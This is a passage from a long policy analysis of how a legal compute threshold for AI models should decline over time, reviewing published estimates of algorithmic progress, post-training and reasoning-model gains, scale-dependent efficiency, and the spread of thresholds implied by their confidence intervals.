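Neither company published its curve to help lawmakers set a compute threshold. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise to stay within each limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this as a way to carry out the White House Accords, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. Kaplan is also discussing how companies might pace their own development. He favors combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

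A limit on loss would be an alternative to a declining compute threshold, and it would not need a halving time. A compute threshold has to fall as better methods let developers reach the same loss with less compute, but a limit on loss could stay the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks perplexity would be a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

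But a limit that developers must not cross puts more pressure on them than a threshold that triggers reporting duties. Kaplan's third objection is that such a limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous than progress in pretraining. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues still consider a limit on perplexity worthwhile and would include it in a larger set of rules, though they think other ways of pacing development are better.

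Compute thresholds are less affected by the shift toward reinforcement learning if they count all the compute a developer uses, as the EU's does, because developers then can't avoid the threshold by moving compute between stages of training.

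## Estimates for post-training and reasoning

If a law counts all the compute a developer uses, its threshold should decline at a rate that reflects progress in post-training as well as pretraining. Epoch AI's February 2026 review lists only three figures specifically for post-training: a set of estimates for individual techniques, an estimate of the jump to reasoning models, and an informal estimate from Anthropic. Only Anthropic's is an annual rate, and the company gives no evidence for it.

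### Gains from individual techniques

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after its initial training, from simply asking it to reason step by step to fine-tuning it to use a calculator or web browser, or having it generate many answers and choosing the best. Because the techniques improve scores on different tests, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, an estimate of how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount.

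They relied entirely on results in other papers, so they could often calculate only a lower bound. For example, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model to judge whether solutions to math problems were correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the fine-tuned "verifier" picked one. A model with 6 billion parameters did better with this method than a model with 175 billion did without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

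Davidson and colleagues could estimate the gain itself for a later verifier, which learned from human judgments of each step instead of only the final answer. This verifier raised a math score by 8 percentage points. About 200 times more pretraining compute had raised it by 20 points. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the verifier's gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

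| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Showing the model a few solved examples | More than 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
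| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | More than 26 on math | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning and selection of code (AlphaCode) | About 6 on coding | 0.45% | Less than 2 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |
| Running the model as an agent that tests and revises its code (LATS) | More than 10 on coding | None | About 80 times |

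Epoch AI puts the usual gain at 5 to 30 times. The one-time work typically uses under 1% of the original training compute, so counting it would hardly change a model's total. Several of the largest gains, however, require far more compute every time someone uses the model.

The gains also vary too much between tasks to give a typical figure for use in a law. Toolformer did no better at translation, even with access to a translation system. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned math and science papers gave a gain of 5 on one math benchmark and 1,700 on a harder one. When the model also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the estimate for the harder benchmark rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. A technique can appear to be worth an enormous amount of compute because extra pretraining does little to improve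 scores on the test.

Researchers also tend to publish results on tests where their technique does well, which inflates the gains. The figure for step-by-step reasoning is probably also too high because the largest model in the comparison was trained on too little data for its size, so it gained less from its extra compute than it should have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller.

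### The jump to reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same measure to a much broader change, the move to reasoning models. OpenAI trained o1, the first such model, with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match it.

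They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the result was about 9. They repeated the calculation with other OpenAI models and on two math benchmarks. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

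OpenAI's reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with. Pretraining loss does not measure their gain over those models because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Only part of the gain came from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a setting that lets it reason for longer, so Ho and Berg could compare the two. Reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold and the two contributions multiply, each is worth a factor of about 3.2. However, the share attributed to training may include some benefit from longer output, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking increased the output by a further 10 to 20 times.

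The curve may understate the gain. Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes compute appear more effective than it is, so matching o1 seems to require less of it.

The tenfold figure is also less certain outside math and science. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. A threshold cut tenfold because of math scores could therefore be too low for a law about persuasion, for example.

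### Anthropic's threefold figure

The annual rate comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic needed a normal pace of AI progress to define a "dramatic acceleration". For 2018 to 2024, it multiplied yearly factors of 4.2 for growth in training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training, which gives about 35. It cited research for the first two factors but called the post-training factor an "informal estimate".

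Anthropic decided when to retest its models without using this estimate. Its policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. At a rate of threefold a year, six months of improvements would amount to a factor of only 1.7.

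The current policy no longer includes the figure. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, lists Version 3.4 as current. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency only in a hypothetical example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. It gives no separate rate for post-training.

Multiplying Anthropic's factor of 2.8 for algorithms by the old figure, which comes from a footnote with no supporting data, would give a combined factor of 8.4 a year and shorten the halving time from about eight months to about four. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be 1.4 × 10^24 instead of 1.3 × 10^25, which is lower by a factor of nine.

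No measured annual rate for post-training appears to have been published in 2026 either. Ho's best guess of 10 times a year for all training is the closest, but dividing it by a pretraining rate does not give a reliable rate for post-training. Dividing by the 2024 study's factor of 3 leaves about 3.3, which would seem to support Anthropic's figure. Dividing by the Rosetta Stone study's 6 leaves 1.7, and dividing by Scher's median of 16 leaves less than 1, which would mean that post-training had become less efficient. The Rosetta Stone and Scher estimates already include some post-training gains, and Ho did not intend his guess to be split this way.

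### Why the gains don't add up to a rate

Measuring a rate requires knowing how much post-training compute successive models used to reach the same capability. Epoch AI concludes that developers publish too little to fit a reliable trend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but a trend would require figures for individual models over several years, with pretraining and post-training listed separately.

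Without those figures, it is impossible to tell better methods from higher spending. According to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. If a model improves because its developer spends ten times more on reinforcement learning, that improvement isn't evidence that reinforcement learning has become more efficient.

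A regulator also cannot multiply the gains from separate techniques. Multiplying the lower bounds for Toolformer, step-by-step reasoning and the verifier gives 20 × 9 × 26, or 4,680, which would reduce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 2 × 10^22. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much smaller than the product, because techniques that help with the same task have diminishing returns. AlphaCode's developers added six improvements one after another, which together gave a gain of only about a factor of 6. In one test, three of the six slightly lowered the share of problems solved.

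Some techniques may also provide only a one-time gain. Once developers generate many answers and submit the most common one, they may not find a much better way to choose. Other techniques have kept improving, as verifiers did when they began to learn from each step of a solution. Davidson and colleagues suggest tracking how the gain from the best available techniques grows over time, which would produce a rate of progress.

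An example shows how much it matters whether a law treats a gain as a single jump or as a trend. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a regulator accepts that reasoning models brought a tenfold gain. The regulator could divide the threshold by ten once. Alternatively, it could spread the gain over two years, which gives an annual factor of √10, or about 3.2, and a halving time of 7.2 months, and then keep applying that rate. Leaving out all other progress, the thresholds would be:

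| Time since the law took effect | Single cut | Two-year trend, projected forward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3 years | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 4 years | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 6 years | 10^25 | 10^23 |

A threshold that follows the trend is too high for the first two years, because developers already have the whole tenfold gain. After two years, it matches a threshold lowered once for that gain. It then keeps falling tenfold every two years, so if post-training brings no further gains, it is ten times too low after four years and a hundred times too low after six.

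The two-year period is also arbitrary. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. Measuring a tenfold gain over those four months instead of two years gives a rate of 1,000 times a year.

A single cut has the opposite weakness: it misses any later progress. In August 2025, Ho and Berg expected high returns from reasoning to continue for at least another year. A law could therefore allow one cut for each well-documented gain and require new evidence before the next. It would also have to avoid counting the same gain twice. The 2024 estimate for pretraining excludes reasoning, so a separate cut could accompany it, but the benchmark-based estimates already include part of the gain from reasoning.

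### Which compute to count

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining has much larger consequences now that developers have scaled up post-training. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if both count. Leaving out reinforcement learning would exempt some of the models that rely on it most.

During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer scores them and uses the scores to adjust the model. Generating the attempts should count as training because they exist only to train the model. A developer might argue that only the adjustments count, since generating attempts uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer. But the EU's total includes compute used to generate synthetic data, and the same reasoning applies to these attempts.

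Counting reinforcement learning makes the missing rate a bigger problem, because a threshold that falls at the pretraining rate could end up too low or too high. Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that pretraining becomes 2.8 times as efficient in a year. A threshold of 10^26 that falls at the pretraining rate would then be 3.6 × 10^25. If reinforcement learning became no more efficient, the capability would still take 6.8 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold would be lower than necessary. If reinforcement learning became ten times as efficient, the capability would take only 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover a model that had it.

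Compute used when people run a model is harder to deal with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that methods for using more of it improve a model's capabilities after training. Adding this compute to the training total would not work well, because it depends on how popular the model becomes, which a developer can't know before release. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A 100,000-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore takes about 2 × 10^16 operations, a tiny fraction of any threshold. A billion such answers take 2 × 10^25 operations but don't make the model any more capable.

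It makes more sense to exclude this compute from the total but account for it when estimating the rate. In the comments on Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one reader objected that newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The reply was that this is simply algorithmic progress, like the adoption of the transformer, although comparisons may be unfair if newer models use much more compute per answer. If a law concerns what a determined user could do, the rate should include gains from long reasoning, because one user's extra compute is small compared with the compute needed to train a model. Researchers should also report results at a fixed limit on compute per answer, because otherwise a decision to let models think for longer would look like a fall in the training compute needed. On Ho and Berg's rough split, a single cut for reasoning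 would lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 with extended thinking and to about 3.2 × 10^25 without it.

Neither way of counting covers improvements that others make after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues warn that rules based on large training runs would miss these, because many more people can afford to fine-tune a model than to train one. They suggest a safety buffer, so that protections apply before a model reaches the capability that causes concern. A fivefold buffer would lower a compute threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^25. The size of the buffer would be a judgment call. Anthropic's original policy used a sixfold buffer in its testing, but the company dropped it in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be.

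## Experiments showing that efficiency gains depend on scale

A schedule with a single halving time assumes that better methods save the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training old and new kinds of language model at several sizes. They concluded that most of the progress in pretraining came from two scale-dependent efficiency gains, both much larger in large training runs than in small ones.

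The study, whose lead author also led the work on falling prices, gives different totals in different versions. The first version, from November 2025, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. The revision of November 11, 2026, lowers that estimate to 3,360-fold, and the figures below come from it unless otherwise noted. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives the higher total, so a law that cited the abstract would rely on a number about twice the current one.

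### Removing components one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on web text. Since they chose the algorithms and the compute themselves, the selection bias Whitfill describes can't affect these measurements.

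| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the rule that transforms signals inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) | 1.67 |
| Newer schedule for the size of each adjustment | Under 1.05 |

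These gains don't multiply when the changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once to imitate the original 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 3.55 for the modern version, but they measured only 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

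Their explanation is that modern components suit each other. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. In the comparison with the LSTM, a regulator who multiplied the separate gains would have set the threshold almost three times too low. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the papers introducing a technique usually report a larger gain than later comparisons find.

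### LSTMs and transformers at rising compute

A factor of 7.9 is very small compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. To see whether the difference came from scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained series of LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, with at most 29 million parameters. They then fitted the scaling law

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−p)

Here 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. The exponent p was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

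Small differences in p have large effects. Setting the two losses equal shows that a modern transformer trained with C operations matches an LSTM trained with an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The gain is therefore proportional to C^0.39, so it grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. The same calculation for the modern transformer and the 2017-style one gives growth of only about 11% per tenfold increase. The gain from switching to transformers thus depended strongly on scale, while the gain from the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested depended on it only weakly.

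Some newer improvements also seem to save a similar share of compute at different scales. *ARO* (2026), a study of a new optimizer, reports that its speedup over two established optimizers stayed roughly constant as models and training runs grew.

The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla law that parameters and data should grow at the same pace. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from this change without training models, by assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculating how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice. The gain is a factor of about 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP, 7 at 10^23, and more than 40 at 10^25, the EU's threshold. The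 earlier advice was nearly right for models of the size Kaplan's team had studied, and wasted a lot of compute only when developers trained much larger ones.

Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. They contributed a factor of roughly 1,300, while everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

Ho and colleagues' total covers only nine years, so annual rates are easier to compare. The total gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years is equivalent to 2.1 times a year, or a halving time of about 11 months. This is slower than the eight months in Ho and colleagues' abstract, but well within their range. At 10^16 FLOP, however, the same innovations give a gain of only about 20-fold, which is 1.3 times a year, or a halving time of around 30 months.

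Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar comparison in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025. The halving time is about seven months if compute grows as it did historically and about 13 months if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. The slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers.

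### How the baseline changes the rate

Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older method the researcher uses for comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, gives a simple example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, and from then until 2025 they only scale the transformers up. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025's scale than at 2018's, a researcher who compares each year's model with an LSTM will find that efficiency rose tenfold, or by almost 40% a year, even though no algorithm improved after 2018.

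Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gains for a series of modern transformers trained with more compute each year. The models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of "dense" transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

A law can avoid this ambiguity because the best methods in use on the day it takes effect are a natural baseline. The threshold should fall only if later methods need less compute than those did. If research stopped that day, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would still take 10^26 five years later, however large the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had become. But a schedule based on the 63% rate would have lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 8.7 × 10^24 by then. The LSTM comparison can help explain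 past progress, but its growth rate shouldn't be used in the threshold formula.

The zero-growth result is less certain than it looks because Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of two for mixture-of-experts models from other papers and assumed it was the same at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, about 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute. These two figures differ too much for either to be a good guide to the size of the gain. A reader commenting on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post announcing the original study, estimated gains of 3- to 6-fold, depending on how small a part of the network each token uses. The reader added that these models need more data per active parameter than dense ones, so a comparison that gives both the same amount will underestimate the benefit. In their revision,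 Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling up these models may be scale-dependent, but exclude those methods because they came after 2023.

### A threshold that falls into smaller training runs

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress on the leading models, whose training compute grows every year, while a declining threshold falls. Suppose both start at 10^26 FLOP, the leading models' compute grows fourfold a year, and the threshold falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. After three years, the leading models use 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold of 6.4 × 10^24. If innovations save less compute in smaller runs, a rate of progress measured on the leading models will be too fast for models near the threshold.

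*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the first version of the Gundlach study as showing progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale. The example below uses those rates to show how a schedule could go wrong. It assumes an annual factor of 2.5 when the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. In the first case, the factor stays constant. In the second, it drops by 0.2 for every tenfold fall in the threshold, which is about the slope between the two rates if they apply at 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. In the third, it drops by 0.5 for every tenfold fall, a number I made up to show a stronger effect. Each year's factor depends on the threshold at the start of that year.

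| Time since the law took effect | Factor stays at 2.5 | Factor drops by 0.2 per tenfold fall | Factor drops by 0.5 per tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 6.4 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| 5 years | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 10 years | 1.0 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^23 |

For the first three years, the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the rate. After ten years, the threshold under the fixed schedule is about four times too low in the milder case and about 30 times too low in the steeper one. By then it would cover many training runs too small to produce the capability the law was written for. A legislature could limit this error by pausing the schedule after each tenfold fall until someone has measured progress at the new level. At a factor of 2.5 a year, a tenfold fall takes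 about two and a half years.

The example may also start from the wrong rate. A threshold of 10^26 is roughly a thousand times the largest scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, and most of Ho and colleagues' models were smaller still. If gains keep growing with compute, progress at 10^26 could be faster than any of these pretraining estimates, and a schedule based on them would lower the threshold too slowly at first and too quickly later. Forethought notes that researchers may find new improvements that only work in very large runs, so past rates are a weaker guide to future ones than if gains were the same at every scale.

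Some gains may shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that removing poor text from the training data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when it is plentiful. For such improvements, a rate measured on the largest models would be too slow once the threshold had fallen a long way.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, part of the case for lowering a threshold at all is also weaker. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Because this would soon undermine a fixed cap, the proposal also restricts research on algorithms. If much of that threefold rate came from scaling up, a developer held below the cap would gain less from new methods, and the cap would work for longer than its designers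 expected.

However, gains that don't depend on scale still help developers below a threshold. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller study in which a University of Chicago team combined three such improvements in a model with 165 million parameters and measured a gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson argues that these improvements could allow large advances in capability with less compute than regulators expect. His team found much larger gains, of 10 to 50 times or more, from innovations that need a lot of compute. But they classified most innovations by reading other papers and didn't test them at several scales, so their study supports Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion only weakly.

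### Objections to the extrapolation

Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^23 FLOP. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI about the first version, notes that its LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and its transformer experiments stopped at 10^18. Estimating efficiency gains at 10^23 FLOP therefore meant "heroically extrapolating" over about five orders of magnitude. The scale-dependence could itself be stronger or weaker at larger scales, so a line fitted to tiny models could be wrong for large ones.

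Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the two exponents. They kept the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed and made the difference 25% larger or smaller. The total gain to 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year, with halving times of about 15 and 9 months respectively. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case, so the conclusion that scale matters is more secure than the estimate of the total gain. But the test varies only the slope of the line, so it can't show whether the line stays straight far beyond the data.

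The slope for LSTMs may also be wrong because researchers have had much less practice scaling them up. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap with transformers or change how it grows. Earlier research is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several designs, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

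The experiments also leave out much of what developers have improved. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so they couldn't measure gains from better data. They cite a study that claimed a tenfold gain from one carefully filtered dataset, although most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. They also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so improvements in handling long documents would hardly show up.

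Comparing GPT-2 with nanochat, a recent small model, gives a rough idea of how much improvements in data could add to gains from algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests seven years later for about a 600th of the training cost, $73 instead of $43,000. The post's guess is that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware and 2.5 from using it more efficiently, neither of which reduces the number of operations, with the rest split into 5 from better algorithms and 8 from better data. On this split, training compute fell about 40-fold, or 1.7 times a year, and the rate would have been below 1.3 without the gains from data. These are one person's guesses about one pair of models, but they suggest that progress at small scale can be faster than experiments on algorithms alone imply.

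These experiments also leave out post-training, whose gains may depend on scale too. Forethought explains that reinforcement learning can only reward a model for successes, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Several studies also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. If reasoning training works poorly below a certain model size, a threshold for small models should be lowered less to account for it. But no one has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute, and Forethought considers the question very uncertain.

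Finally, Ho objects that models became much more capable in the year before he wrote, although training compute had grown little. Scale-dependent algorithms can't explain that, because their gains grow only when compute does. He thinks better data is the likelier cause, and concludes that both data and scale contributed to the fast rates in earlier studies. A legislature that corrects a published rate only for scale could therefore leave out improvements that help small models as much as large ones.

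### Measuring over shorter intervals

Comparing a 2023 transformer with a 2012 LSTM maximizes the distortion, because compute grew enormously between the two. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the distortion is much smaller when developers compare their methods with those of a few months or a year earlier. He is addressing whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own algorithms without more hardware, but his argument applies equally well to estimating a rate of algorithmic progress for a law.

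He explains it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, using better algorithms. According to the company's scaling curve, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. Part of this gain may exist only because the company used three times as much compute in 2026. To remove that part, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

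Rates of 3.3 and 2.5 times a year correspond to halving times of about seven and nine months. That difference is worth correcting, but it is small compared with the gap between the halving times that Gundlach and colleagues' totals imply, which are 11 months at large scale and 30 months at small scale. Over a few months compute grows less than threefold, so the distortion should be smaller still. A recent baseline also has the advantage of leaving out the growing benefit of switches developers made long ago.

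Davidson is guessing at how AI companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right. Short intervals also magnify errors. If a regulator converts a three-month comparison into an annual factor, a 10% error grows to about 46%, so the law should use several consecutive comparisons, not just the latest.

Frequent comparisons also don't help when the threshold has fallen far below the leading models, because companies compare methods at the scale of their newest models. A regulator could ask for the comparison at the threshold instead. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the developer would report the performance that last year's methods reach with 10^25 FLOP and the compute that this year's methods need to match it. If this year's methods need 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that figure becomes the next threshold, without any assumption about how the rate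 of progress varies with scale. Cunningham and colleagues already list efficiency estimates at several scales among the data they would like AI companies to share.

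## What the confidence intervals do to the threshold

Until developers publish efficiency comparisons made at the threshold, a legislature has to take its rate from existing estimates. Most of these have wide ranges, and the schedules they imply diverge more each year.

### The thresholds each estimate implies

Every schedule in the table starts at 10^26 FLOP. The slow and fast rates are the ends of each published range. Halving times are in months, and the other rates are annual factors.

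| Estimate | Rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining, preprint | Slow: 14.3 months | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| | Central: 8.4 months | 3.7 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| | Fast: 4.5 months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^21 |
| The same study, NeurIPS version, pooled | Slow: 24.6 months | 7.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
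| | Central: 7.5 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| | Fast: 0.9 months | 9.7 × 10^21 | 9.1 × 10^13 | 850,000 |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | Central: 16 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | Slow: 25.4 months | 7.2 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| | Central: 8.95 months | 3.9 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| | Fast: 3.55 months | 9.6 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^22 | 8.2 × 10^20 |
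| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | Slow: 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| | Central: 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| | Fast: 50 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^17 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, task length | Slow: 1.9 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| | Central: 3.5 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| | Fast: 37 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
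| Scher, median | Central: 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 9.5 × 10^19 |

The preprint's range is among the narrowest here, but the thresholds at its slow and fast ends differ by a factor of 3.5 after one year, 45 after three and about 560 after five. At the fast end, a thousand A100 chips running at full speed could reach the three-year threshold in about two weeks, and a single A100 could reach the five-year threshold in a year.

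The fast bound of the NeurIPS version's 95% interval makes no sense as a schedule, because after three years one A100 would cross the threshold in a third of a second. The slow bound leaves the threshold above the EU's 10^25 FLOP even after five years. A legislature that took the interval literally would have to accept that the threshold might hardly need to fall, or that it might soon cover all computing.

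The table gives no range for Hernandez and Brown's estimate or Scher's median, but that doesn't make them more precise, since both rest on very few models.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A range can reflect sampling error, disagreement between equations, or doubt about whether a study measured the right thing. The ranges in the table don't all reflect the same sources of uncertainty.

Sampling error is the uncertainty from having only some of the models a researcher might have collected. Ho and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping, which means refitting the equation to many random resamples of the data. The resulting interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months assumes that the equation is right. It also describes an average over many years, so the rate in a single year could easily fall outside it. 2026 may be such a year, since Cotra and Denain found OpenAI's loss falling much faster then.

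Disagreement between equations can be much larger. The pooled interval in the preprint by Ho and colleagues is 1.5 to 17.6 months. After three years, the two ends give thresholds of 6 × 10^18 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which differ by a factor of about four million instead of 45. Most of the increase comes from the 1.5-month end.

The Rosetta Stone study shows both kinds of uncertainty at once. Ho and colleagues calculated a separate rate, with its own 95% interval, from each of the three Llama families:

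| Family used to estimate the effect of compute | Annual factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

The central estimate from Llama 3.1 is twice the upper bound from either of the other families. A researcher with data on only one family would have published an interval that excluded another family's result.

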